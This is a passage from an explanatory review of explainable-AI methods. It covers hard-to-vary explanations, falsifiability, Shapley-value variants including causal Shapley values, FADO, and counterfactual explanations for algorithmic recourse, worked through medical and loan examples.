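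The result also depends on the measure of complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three: the number of entities an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. If only new entities count, the weekend exception might add no complexity, since weekends are already an accepted concept. The explanation with the exception would then score −0.28, which is better than the original's −0.31. Description length depends on vocabulary, so a doctor can say in two words what a programmer needs a paragraph to describe. In their companion paper on the philosophy of mechanistic interpretability, Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts, prior beliefs and purposes. They regard the right measure of simplicity as an open question. Researchers can still choose a measure before they see the results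 and check whether another would change the ranking.

A commenter on *The worldview of David Deutsch*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that "hard to vary" is just Occam's razor, because it describes an explanation with no redundant parts. Elton quotes Deutsch's answer that many simple explanations, such as "Demeter did it", are easy to vary. This is a good answer for Deutsch's informal idea, but it works less well for the formula, which combines a measure of fit with a penalty for complexity, much like standard statistical versions of Occam's razor.

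A rigid hypothesis can still be false. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model whose training data mention only male doctors and no other men. One of its neurons determines whether a Spanish translation uses the masculine form. "The neuron detects doctors" and "the neuron detects men" fit those data equally well, and neither has an extra part that could be adjusted. Only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Rigidity is meant to make errors easier to find, not to prove a hypothesis true. Here, testing the model on a sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse would distinguish the two hypotheses.

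A local maximum also might not be the best explanation. The formula compares a hypothesis only with its near neighbours, so a very different hypothesis might score higher. Testing small edits will never reveal this, so someone has to propose the rival and compare the two directly. The definition of accuracy has a related weakness, because it covers only the data used to build the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat success on new data as a separate virtue, and an analyst should hold back some patients' data to measure it.

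They also offer a test for excuses, based on the work of the philosopher Samuel Schindler. Someone adds an assumption H to an explanation E to deal with an awkward result. With B for background knowledge, H is ad hoc to the degree

P(H) − P(H | E, B)

Suppose the interval hypothesis fails on a maternity ward. The original hypothesis makes the assumption "The model ignores intervals where frequent testing is routine" more likely, because routine tests don't indicate concern. If the assumption's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the measure is −0.5 and the assumption is not ad hoc. The probability of "The model ignores intervals on the third floor" might instead fall from 0.02 to 0.01, which gives 0.01. The positive sign correctly marks this assumption as ad hoc, but the value is tiny because the measure can never exceed P(H), the assumption's initial probability. The most far-fetched assumptions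 therefore seem barely ad hoc, and a ratio of the two probabilities would identify them better.

### Claims that a test can refute

Lee and colleagues want explanations of models to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, so that people can use them to evaluate models. They call a claim falsifiable if a targeted test or intervention could in principle prove it wrong. Causal scrubbing, for instance, tests a hypothesis about a network by swapping internal values that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable.

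They find that many current claims about the insides of networks are not rigid enough. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours at once, or works on one input and fails on a similar one. In one case, researchers studying chat-format text found a feature for refusing requests, but it didn't carry over to ordinary web text. A supporter could reply that the feature means refusal "in chats". That may be true, but such an exception needs its own evidence.

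Müller, Toborek and colleagues argue in *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI* that a theory of an opaque model should be easy for an algorithm to revise after each new observation, so they seem to want the opposite of rigidity. Their program, CoBoT, describes a model with boxes. Each box has a set of ranges for the important inputs and a predicted class. When a new case falls in a box with the wrong class, the program breaks up that box and builds smaller ones that fit all the cases so far. If two theories fit the observations equally well, users may choose whichever they find more useful.

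Revising a theory can be compatible with rigidity. Popper also expected scientists to replace refuted theories, and Müller and colleagues require good predictions on unseen cases. But a program that can always redraw its boxes will always fit past cases, so that fit is no evidence for the theory. Only unseen cases test the theory, and each revision must be tested on new ones.

Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, developed a way to score explanations that take the form of a story, in which one event leads to another and finally to something rare. The person explaining has to say which events are root causes, where something abnormal happened, and which followed in the normal way. The score is

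1 − log P(all events in the story | do(root causes)) / log P(rare event)

A score near 1 means that the other events were to be expected once the root causes had happened. In the paper's example, event A happens once in 1,000 cases and B always follows it. C follows B once in 1,000 cases, and D follows C once in 100. Each later event can happen only if the one before it does, so D has a probability of 1 in 100 million. If A and C are the root causes, only the step from C to D remains surprising, and the score is 1 − 2/8 = 3/4. If A is the only root cause, the score is 3/8.

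Calling D a root cause as well raises the score to 1. Declaring every event abnormal always gives a perfect score, but such an explanation would predict nothing. Haghighat and Janzing therefore prefer explanations with few root causes. This preference serves the same purpose as the complexity penalty in the hv formula.

They also tried the method on a large language model, asking it to explain how an imaginary man became homeless. In its story, untreated schizophrenia cost him his jobs, he lost his flat, he had no family support, and he ended up on the streets. In separate conversations, the same model estimated the probability of each step at 0.55, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.2, and the probability of long-term homelessness at 0.0005. With schizophrenia as the root cause, the story scored only 0.29. The weakest link ran from losing the flat to having no family support. Losing the flat doesn't explain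 the lack of support, but the illness partly does, because his sibling had cut contact after a psychotic episode. A version of the story without that link scored higher.

Researchers can question a human expert in the same way. A doctor might say that a patient's decline worried the staff, who ordered hourly tests, which triggered a rare alert. If the decline is the only root cause, the doctor must also accept that worried staff usually order hourly tests and that hourly tests usually trigger the alert. The hospital can check both claims against its ordinary records. Without such data, the score measures only whether the doctor's beliefs are consistent with each other. Haghighat and Janzing stress that a high score doesn't prove an explanation valid, because the causal graph may be wrong.

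### Agreement between methods

People often trust an explanation because it is robust, meaning that several methods support it. Robustness is different from rigidity. *How can we trust opaque systems* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) sets out two requirements for robustness. First, each method must be consistent, giving similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. Second, different methods with the same goal must agree about the same case, within some tolerance, and must stop agreeing when they are given different cases.

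Popular methods often fail. Schuster and Boge cite studies in which SHAP rarely agreed with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one case. Other researchers found that many kinds of heatmap looked very similar for trained networks and untrained ones with random weights, so these heatmaps can hardly show what a network learned.

Passing would not guarantee a correct explanation either, because all the methods may share an error. For example, SHAP and LIME both alter a patient's inputs, so both may test the model on patients who could not exist. Schuster and Boge also let the tolerances depend on the context, so a researcher should set them before comparing the methods. Otherwise, loosening them later could hide any disagreement.

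Suppose SHAP, LIME and a shuffling test all show that the flagged patient's score depends mainly on the times of the blood tests. That finding is robust, but it doesn't make the illness hypothesis any more rigid, because its supporter could explain the opposite result just as easily. The interval hypothesis was rigid before anyone ran a test, and it would still be rigid if the methods gave conflicting results or the tests refuted it.

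## How does an expert's causal graph change feature scores?

SHAP can produce different sets of scores for the same patient and model, depending on how it handles inputs that it treats as unknown. An expert's causal graph is one way to decide how to handle them. The choice matters only when the inputs depend on one another, as they usually do in medicine.

### The Shapley formula

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed his formula in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the patient's score and the average score. Imagine revealing the patient's inputs one at a time and working out after each one what score to expect. Each input earns the change in that expectation when it appears. The change can depend on which inputs came earlier, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible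 order:

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φ<sub>i</sub> is the credit for input i, and n is the number of inputs. S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The value v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known.

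Shapley proved that no other formula has all of the following properties. The credits add up to the whole difference. An input that never changes v gets nothing, and two inputs that always change v equally get equal credit. If v is the sum of two simpler games, the credits are sums too. But these properties hold for any v, so they can't show which v is right. A model can't usually run with inputs missing, and someone has to decide how to fill them in:

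- Independent filling keeps the known values and takes the missing ones from randomly chosen patients, whatever the known values are. In symbols, v(S) = E[f(x<sub>S</sub>, X<sub>rest</sub>)], where f is the model and E means the average.
- Conditioning takes the missing values from patients who share the known ones, so v(S) = E[f(X) | X<sub>S</sub> = x<sub>S</sub>].
- Causal Shapley values, which Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, proposed, set the known inputs by intervention in the expert's graph. The missing inputs then take the values that would follow, so v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X<sub>S</sub> = x<sub>S</sub>)].

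The names for these methods are confusing because they differ between papers. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call filling in inputs independently "interventional" and conditioning "observational", while Heskes and colleagues call them "marginal" and "conditional". Software that offers "interventional" SHAP therefore usually does the former and contains no causal graph of the patient.

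### One patient, several answers

Suppose a model's score equals X2, the size of a patient's fall in blood pressure. The model also receives X1, an infection marker in the blood, but does not use it. Both inputs have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They are linearly related with a correlation of 0.8, so patients with X1 = 1 have an average X2 of 0.8. One patient has X1 = X2 = 1. This patient's score is 1 and the average score is 0, which leaves 1 point to divide between the two inputs.

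Three of the four values of v are the same under every method. Knowing nothing gives the average, so v(∅) = 0. Knowing the pressure fixes the score, so v({X2}) = 1 and v({X1, X2}) = 1. Only v({X1}), the score to expect from the marker alone, is still open. Call it *a*. There are two orders in which to reveal the inputs:

- Marker first: the marker earns *a* − 0 = *a*, and the pressure earns 1 − *a*.
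- Pressure first: the pressure earns 1 − 0 = 1, and the marker earns 1 − 1 = 0.

The averages are *a*/2 for the marker and 1 − *a*/2 for the pressure. Independent filling takes the pressure from all patients, so *a* = 0, and the marker's score is 0 and the pressure's is 1. Conditioning takes it from patients with a marker of 1, so *a* = 0.8, and the marker's score is 0.4 and the pressure's is 0.6.

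Causal Shapley values depend on the expert's graph, even when the patient, the model and the data stay the same. If the expert says that X1 causes X2, then setting the marker to 1 produces an average pressure fall of *a* = 0.8, and the scores are (0.4, 0.6). The expert might instead say that a third condition, such as severe inflammation, causes both. Setting the marker then removes the arrow from inflammation to the marker and does not change the pressure, so *a* = 0 and the scores are (0, 1).

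Christopher Frye, Ilya Feige and Colin Rowat proposed another use of the graph. Their asymmetric Shapley values average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If the marker causes the pressure fall, the only permitted order is marker first, and the scores are (0.8, 0.2). The table gives the scores for four possible graphs, with the marker's score first. Its last column combines Heskes and colleagues' interventions with this ordering rule.

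| Expert's graph | Independent filling | Conditioning | Causal Shapley | Causal Shapley, causes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker causes pressure fall | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| Pressure fall causes marker | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| A third condition causes both | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Each affects the other | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) |

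Frye and colleagues' own version uses conditioning, so it gives (0.4, 0.6) when a third condition causes both features. Heskes and colleagues object that this credits the marker with an influence it doesn't have.

### Direct effects, indirect effects and arrows

The marker gets 0.4 even though the model doesn't use it, because the marker affects other inputs. Heskes and colleagues split each feature score into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the model's expected score when the model receives the patient's value for one input and the other missing inputs keep their previous distribution. The indirect effect is the further change when that distribution shifts in response to the input's value. The marker's direct effect is 0. Its indirect effect is 0.8 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, which averages to 0.4.

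Separating direct and indirect effects is more useful when the model uses the marker. Suppose the score is X2 + 0.5 × X1, and the marker causes the pressure fall. The patient's score is now 1.5. The marker gets a direct effect of 0.5 and an indirect effect of 0.4, and the pressure gets the remaining 0.6. A chart that showed only the marker's total of 0.9 would combine how the model uses the marker with the expert's belief that the marker affects pressure. Independent filling gives the marker 0.5 and the pressure 1, because it can only represent direct effects.

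*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Shapley Flow, by Jiaxuan Wang, Jenna Wiens and Scott Lundberg, as assigning credit to the arrows of the graph instead of to the inputs. In the original example, if the marker causes the pressure fall and we compare the patient with one whose values are both 0, the arrow from marker to pressure carries 0.8. Everything else that affects the pressure contributes 0.2, and the arrow from pressure to score carries the full 1. The diagram contains two of the earlier answers, since the arrows that enter the score carry (0, 1), as with independent filling, and the credit at the start of the chain is (0.8, 0.2), as with asymmetric values. A doctor can see both without choosing between them, although a diagram for thirty inputs would be much harder to read than a list.

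Heskes and colleagues tried the methods on a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13°C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, which is cool for October and warm for December. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the October day and 6,241 for the December day. Independent filling explained both predictions in almost the same way, mainly by the temperature. Asymmetric values attributed them mostly to the season, and causal Shapley values attributed them to both temperature and season. Heskes and colleagues find the causal Shapley values the most natural, but they had not yet tested that on users.

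Heskes and colleagues also found a serious weakness in asymmetric values. Take a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The average output is 1/2. When the output is 1, each input gets a score of 1/4, since neither is informative without the other. Suppose an expert adds an arrow of zero strength from the first input to the second. The asymmetric scores change to 0 for the first input and 1/2 for the second, although the model and the data are the same. Causal Shapley values stay at 1/4 each. Heskes and colleagues therefore recommend asymmetric values mainly where there is a clear order in time.

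### When the expert knows only part of the graph

Heskes and colleagues ask the expert only to sort the inputs into groups and put the groups in causal order. The expert doesn't have to say how the inputs within a group affect one another, which helps because few experts could draw every causal arrow among thirty clinical measurements. In the bicycle model, the long-term trend came first, then two variables for the season, then all the weather variables.

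For each group, the expert must also say whether its members are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. Setting one member changes the others only if they influence one another. Heskes and colleagues chose a hidden common cause for the season variables and mutual influence for the weather variables. They then estimated the strength of the relations from the training data, assuming that the variables jointly follow a normal distribution.

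This scheme includes the two older methods as special cases. If the expert puts every input into one group, causal Shapley values equal the scores from independent filling when the inputs share a hidden common cause, and the scores from conditioning when they influence one another. So a doctor who reads ordinary SHAP scores as describing causes in the body is in effect assuming that no input affects any other, which is false for most sets of clinical measurements.

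Even with a complete and correct graph, the data may not determine the effect of an intervention if hidden causes connect the inputs. An expert can also be wrong about an arrow, and because the scores will still add up exactly, their total will not reveal the mistake.

### True to the model or true to the data?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that explaining a model requires no causal graph of the world, only the knowledge that the model's inputs determine its output. They distinguish a patient's actual blood pressure from the number in the software's input field. The two are normally equal, but anyone can change the number without affecting the patient or the other fields. Intervening on some input fields therefore leaves the missing inputs with their usual distribution, as independent filling assumes. For the patient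 above, the scores are (0, 1) whatever the doctor believes about infection.

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined v by conditioning and used independent filling as an easier-to-compute approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that v should instead be defined by independent filling, and they warn against attempts to "improve" SHAP by approximating the conditional values more closely.

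They supported this with experiments on linear models, including some trained on movement data from smartphones. They defined an input's correct score as its coefficient times its distance from the average. Independent filling came much closer to these scores than conditioning did. But Chen and colleagues' formulas show that, for a linear model, independent filling calculates that product by definition, so the experiments could hardly have favoured conditioning. The argument about input fields is much stronger evidence for their view.

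Heskes and colleagues accept that independent filling explains the algorithm, but object that it ignores root causes, such as a genetic marker that affects the prediction only through symptoms. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland object that independent filling tests the model on combinations of values that never occur, which can give strongly correlated inputs implausibly large scores. For instance, it might combine a very high infection marker with the blood pressure of a healthy person. The model's output for such a patient shows how the software behaves, but may have little to do with any decision the hospital will see. Other researchers have proposed a compromise that still intervenes on the inputs but uses only realistic combinations.

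Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. They first consider a model trained on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict whether people will default on loans. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by their scores and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the ranking from independent filling than with the ranking from conditioning. Conditioning had given credit to inputs that were merely correlated with the ones the model used, and changing those inputs did not affect the prediction. Chen and colleagues therefore call independent filling "true to the model".

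Chen and colleagues' second case is a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew the right answer. They then fitted a Lasso model, which tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Rankings based on conditioning, which they call "true to the data", recovered more of the 40 genes than rankings based on independent filling, because conditioning spreads credit across each group. But independent filling did about as well when they trained an elastic net, a model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. That took seconds, while preparing the calculation for conditioning took six hours.

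Both tests are fair, but neither shows that the scores identify causes. The loan test changes numbers on a form, but a real applicant who changed one thing might alter several others. In the gene test, spreading credit across correlated genes helps because each group may contain a true cause, but the harmless genes in the group get credit too. Scores that are "true to the data" reflect its correlations, so in Carriero and colleagues' simulated hospital, conditioning would presumably still have credited the insulin prescription.

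Conditioning can nevertheless reveal indirect dependence that independent filling misses. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from the records of 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. Independent filling gave body mass index a score of zero, while conditioning gave it some credit because it correlates with the model's inputs. The same effect could help an auditor check whether a bank's model depends indirectly on ethnicity after the bank has removed it as an input. Comparing the two sets of scores would therefore be more informative than using either alone.

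Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, also explain a model without an expert's graph. They treat each input in turn as a treatment, like a drug in a medical study, and the model's output as the outcome. They weight the recorded cases so that the chosen input no longer correlates with the others, estimate its average effect on the output, and count that effect as zero if it is not statistically significant. Such studies normally have to assume that no hidden cause affects both the treatment and the outcome. That assumption is much safer here if the analyst has recorded all of the model's inputs, because the output depends only on them.

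### When a model's behaviour does reveal causes

The two goals can coincide. In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie studied partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes as one input changes and the others are filled in independently. At a value x, the plot's height is

Σ<sub>z</sub> f(x, z) P(z)

where z stands for the other inputs. This is Pearl's formula for the effect of a treatment, with the model's prediction in place of the real outcome. The plot can therefore show the input's effect in the world, but only under certain conditions:

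- The model must predict well enough to stand in for the real relationship between inputs and outcome.
- An expert must supply a causal graph in which the other inputs satisfy Pearl's back-door criterion. None of them may be an effect of the input in question, and together they must block every path through which a common cause could link that input to the outcome.
- The analyst needs a tool, such as the partial dependence plot, that displays the relationship.

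Suppose a model predicts organ failure from the infection marker and the pressure fall, and the expert believes that the marker affects the pressure, which in turn affects the organs. The plot for pressure can be read causally if there is no hidden common cause, but the plot for the marker can't. Pressure is an effect of the marker, so filling in pressure values independently of the marker leaves out the marker's effect through pressure. In Carriero and colleagues' simulation, the plot for insulin would fail for a different reason, which is that the common cause, diabetes, was not an input.

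These conditions are hard to meet, and testing the model cannot show that the second one holds. But they give the expert the job of checking each input against the graph before anyone reads its plot as a causal effect.

### Can an algorithm replace the expert?

Ng and colleagues' method, Causal SHAP, draws the graph from data. It works in several steps:

1. The PC algorithm starts with a line between every pair of variables. It removes a line if the two variables are independent once others are held fixed, then works out the direction of as many remaining lines as it can.
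2. A second algorithm, IDA, estimates the strength of each arrow by regression. The program multiplies the strengths along each path from an input to the outcome and adds up the paths.
3. The program calculates Shapley values, filling in missing inputs according to the graph. It multiplies each value by that input's share of the total causal strength, and rescales the results so that they add up to the difference between the prediction and the average.

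In one test, Ng and colleagues simulated people whose smoking and stress raised their risk of lung cancer and also made them drink more coffee. Coffee had no effect on cancer. A standard version of SHAP gave coffee a score of 1.95, and Causal SHAP gave it 0. Causal SHAP's scores for smoking and stress were also much closer to the reference values. Ng and colleagues report root mean squared errors of 0.017 for Causal SHAP and 3.92 for standard SHAP, but these figures are sums of squared errors. The correct root mean squared errors are about 0.09 and 1.40.

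The reference values are a bigger problem. Ng and colleagues calculated them by applying SHAP with only the true causes as inputs, so methods score better on the test if they ignore coffee. But the model being explained received data on coffee and may have used it. Causal SHAP gives zero to any input with no causal path to the outcome, even if the model relies on it heavily. A developer checking whether a cancer model relied on coffee would be falsely reassured.

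Ng and colleagues also tested the method on real data about irritable bowel syndrome and colorectal cancer. They gave a model its inputs one at a time, starting with those each method ranked highest, and measured how well it separated patients with the disease from those without it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Causal SHAP came first with 0.8594 and 0.6271, but the runners-up scored 0.8589 and 0.6263. These gaps are far smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The test measures how useful the inputs are for prediction, so it can't show whether the graph is right. The PC algorithm also assumes that no hidden variable influences the data, an assumption a doctor would rarely accept for real patients.

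Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, leave out the predictive model altogether. Their program, also called FADO, takes a table of data and estimates how much the outcome Y would change if someone changed each variable:

τ<sub>i</sub> = ( E[Y | do(X<sub>i</sub> = +1)] − E[Y | do(X<sub>i</sub> = −1)] ) / σ<sub>Y</sub>

The inputs are standardised, so the change runs from one standard deviation below the average to one above it. σ<sub>Y</sub> is the standard deviation of the outcome. Flaxman and colleagues generated many artificial datasets from random structural causal models of eleven types. Since they knew the equations behind each dataset, they could calculate the true effects. They trained a neural network to predict these effects from the dataset alone, and the network can analyse a new dataset without further training.

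They tested it on 500 new artificial systems of each kind. The table shows how closely the estimates correlated with the true effects for systems with five variables. LiNGAM, an older algorithm, infers a causal graph by assuming that relations are linear, chance variation is not normally distributed, and there are no hidden causes.

| Type of system | FADO | SHAP | LiNGAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, normal noise | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
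| Linear, other noise | 0.98 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Polynomial | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Random neural network | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Hidden common cause | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Mixed types of variable | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

SHAP's low figures confirm that its scores are a poor guide to the effects of interventions, which they were not designed to predict. Causal Shapley values correlated with the true effects at only 0.52 to 0.77, even with the true causal model. They also measure something different, because they divide credit for a prediction among the inputs. Do-Shapley is a fairer comparison for FADO because it divides up the effects of interventions, though it also needs the true causal model. FADO did slightly better than do-Shapley on the systems without hidden causes. Correct causal knowledge helped most on the systems with hidden causes, where the data were least informative. There,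 do-Shapley scored 0.94 and 0.98, and FADO scored 0.80 and 0.91.

FADO did worse on some real data. Flaxman and colleagues used an experiment in which a company sent marketing e-mails to randomly chosen customers and recorded who visited its website. They added a column that copied the outcome with some noise. Changing that column can't make anyone visit the website, but FADO estimated its effect at 1.03. It estimated the e-mail's effect at −0.01, whereas the experiment had shown 0.22. SHAP also ranked the false column first. Someone who knew how the company had collected the data would have removed that column.

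On 124 real randomised trials, FADO's estimates of the treatment effect correlated at 0.85 with the trial results. CausalPFN, a similar network that requires the user to specify which column is the treatment, reached 0.96. FADO often underestimates the size of effects, and in simulations its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 39% to 82% of the time. Flaxman and colleagues recommend it for ranking variables, not for measuring effects. A scientist could reasonably use it to decide which variables to investigate first.

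In FADO, the expert's role has shifted to designing the artificial training data, which represent no particular field. Flaxman and colleagues prove that this approach has a limit. Suppose a table contains only the infection marker and the pressure fall, both normally distributed, with the same correlation of 0.8 as before. The marker's effect is 1.6 if it causes the pressure fall and 0 if the pressure fall causes it. Both graphs produce identical data, so the best estimate from a network trained on them equally often would be 0.8, which is wrong in either case. Data from more patients would not help, but a doctor who knew which change comes first could rule out one of the graphs.

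## How can a causal model answer "what if" and "why not"?

When a bank refuses someone a loan, the applicant usually wants to know why the bank didn't approve it and what would have changed the decision. Feature scores don't directly answer either question, because they don't show which change would have led to a different result.

The usual answer in XAI is the counterfactual explanation, which Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell introduced in 2017. A program looks for the input x′ that is closest to the applicant's own input x and gets a different decision from the model f:

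minimise distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

The developer chooses how to measure distance and can exclude impossible changes, such as becoming younger. These explanations are always true of the model because they use its actual outputs, as the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out, but they can still be bad advice.

### The loan example

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, study what a person can do to reverse an unfavourable decision, which researchers call recourse. In their main example, a bank grants a loan if

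income + 5 × savings ≥ 225,000

The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings, which gives 200,000. A counterfactual explanation would recommend an income of $100,000 with the same savings, or savings of $30,000 with the same income. But people in this example save 30% of any extra income:

savings = 0.3 × income + background

The background term stands for everything else that affects this applicant's savings. Three steps show what a rise in income to $85,000 would do:

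1. Infer the background conditions. The applicant's background term is 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Intervene. Set income to 85,000 and leave the equation for savings as it is.
3. Recompute. Savings become 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000, and the total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The bank approves the loan.

Each extra dollar of income adds 1 to the total directly and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 through savings, so a $10,000 raise closes the gap of 25,000. An applicant who followed the ordinary explanation would seek a raise two and a half times as large as necessary.

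The first step makes the result specific to this applicant. Someone with the same income but only $20,000 in savings has a background term of −2,500 and would need to earn $95,000. Although the applicant is asking about the future, the answer requires the counterfactual calculation because it depends on the applicant's own circumstances.

### When the smallest change is bad advice

Ignoring causes can also lead to underestimating how much a person needs to change. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 seems to need another 0.5 of income. But if people spend a share *a* of any extra income, the applicant needs another 0.5 / (1 − *a*), which is 1 when *a* is one half, and no raise is enough if people spend all of it.

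In another of Karimi and colleagues' examples, a farming team wants a better rice harvest, and a counterfactual explanation recommends a field at a higher altitude. But every 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by about 1°C, so the predicted harvest may not improve.

Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual explanation generally produces the situation it describes only if the changed inputs don't affect any others. Otherwise the person also has to keep the other inputs from changing. To reach an income of $100,000 with savings of exactly $25,000, the loan applicant would have to save none of the extra money. Karimi and colleagues therefore suggest calling these explanations "contrastive" instead of "counterfactual".

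They also tried their method on a German credit dataset, using a graph in which age and sex affect the size of a loan, which affects the repayment period. A 32-year-old man had borrowed $1,938 over 24 months, and a model rated him a risky customer. The ordinary method recommended waiting six years. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. Karimi and colleagues measured effort by the size of each change relative to that variable's range, and the causal advice took 42% less. Across 50 people with unfavourable ratings, the ordinary advice required on average 39% more effort than the causal advice with one type of credit model and 65% more with another.

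These figures are weak evidence about real borrowers, none of whom tried the advice. Karimi and colleagues used their own causal model to calculate what each action would achieve, and they had already proved that the best action according to a correct causal model never takes more effort than a successful action based on the ordinary explanation.

The calculation also depends on what kind of action the person takes. A gift from relatives adds to the applicant's savings without ending the habit of saving 30%, so the equation for savings still applies. A farmer who builds a climate-controlled greenhouse sets the temperature directly, so altitude no longer affects it. Some variables, such as a credit score, can change only through their causes. An expert has to specify which of these cases applies to each variable.

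### What has to stay the same

Even the correct advice to earn $85,000 can mislead. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, points out that the applicant might conclude that savings no longer matter and spend some of them, in which case the bank would refuse again. Beckers distinguishes three ways to read the claim that a higher income would have changed the decision:

- All other variables keep their values. The applicant needs $100,000.
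- The other variables respond to the change. The applicant needs $85,000.
- Some named variables keep their values while the rest respond.

Beckers wants an explanation to name the variables that keep their values and those the person must not interfere with. For this applicant, the explanation would be that $85,000 is enough if the background term stays at 2,500 and savings continue to follow income.

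The background can also change without anyone interfering. Plečko and colleagues imagine an exam in which

score = office hours + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

and students need a score of 1 to pass. Office hours equal 1 for students who attended them and 0 for the others. The remaining terms vary from student to student around an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. A student who didn't attend scores 0. The standard counterfactual keeps ability, stress and sleep exactly as they were, so it predicts a score of 1 and a pass. By the time of the resit, though, only ability is sure to be the same. If stress and sleep vary afresh, the chance of passing is only one half. The loan advice has the same weakness, because $85,000 brings the applicant exactly to the threshold and a single unexpected bill could lead to another refusal.

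Sometimes no amount of ordinary data can settle what would happen to one person. Suppose a training course raises the average test score from 0 to 1, people need a score of 1 to qualify, and someone who hasn't taken the course scores 0.5. In one of Plečko and colleagues' models, everybody gains exactly 1, so this person would score 1.5 after the course. In the other, people who are above average without the course are equally far below average with it, so this person would stay at 0.5. Both models predict the same results for every survey and randomised experiment, because they give the same spread of scores with the course and the same spread without it. Karimi and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the background term is added to the rest of the equation, while *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) treats the equations as unknown. Plečko and colleagues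 recommend collecting data on the same people before and after they act, which can show how closely the two results are related.

### Does a counterfactual explain the model?

An explanation that gives poor advice may still help someone understand the software. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, argues that counterfactual explanations provide causal understanding of a model. For Baron, this means having true beliefs about which inputs caused the model to give one output rather than another, which is separate from understanding how income and savings are related in the outside world.

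Baron applies Woodward's interventionist account to the model's inputs. A counterfactual explanation describes the kind of intervention this account requires. For example, entering $100,000 as the income in the bank's program, with savings unchanged, would have led to approval, even if the applicant doesn't earn that much. If an explanation changes several inputs together, Baron treats them as parts of one cause. Every counterfactual explanation therefore identifies at least one cause of the output.

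The explanation may leave out some changes that would reverse the decision, because the program reports only the closest ones. Baron imagines a loan applicant called Alex, who suspects that the model used his race against him. A dishonest bank could define distance so that any change of race counts as larger than any change of income or savings. Race would then never appear in the explanation, even if changing it alone would reverse the decision. Programs that report only feasible changes also omit race, though not out of dishonesty, because applicants can't change it. Either way, Alex couldn't tell whether he had grounds for a complaint.

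Baron's solution is to give people two lists. The first contains every input or group of inputs that caused the output. It is guaranteed to be complete and could be a searchable database. The second contains practical changes. The lists differ because some changes that might reverse a decision, such as paying off $200,000 of debt, aren't realistic suggestions.

The complete list may take too much computation to produce. A model with 30 inputs has more than a billion possible groups of inputs, each with many combinations of values, and Baron leaves open whether the search is feasible. His definition of part of a cause is also too broad. Suppose the model ignores Alex's suburb, and changing his income would reverse the decision. Changing both would also reverse it, so Baron's wording would count the suburb as part of a cause.

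### Actual causes

Philosophers and computer scientists have worked on this problem under the name of actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event. The simplest test asks whether the outcome would have happened but for the supposed cause. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use a refined version by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, with three conditions:

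1. The cause and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing the cause would have changed the outcome, if necessary while some other variables keep the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the cause meets the second condition.

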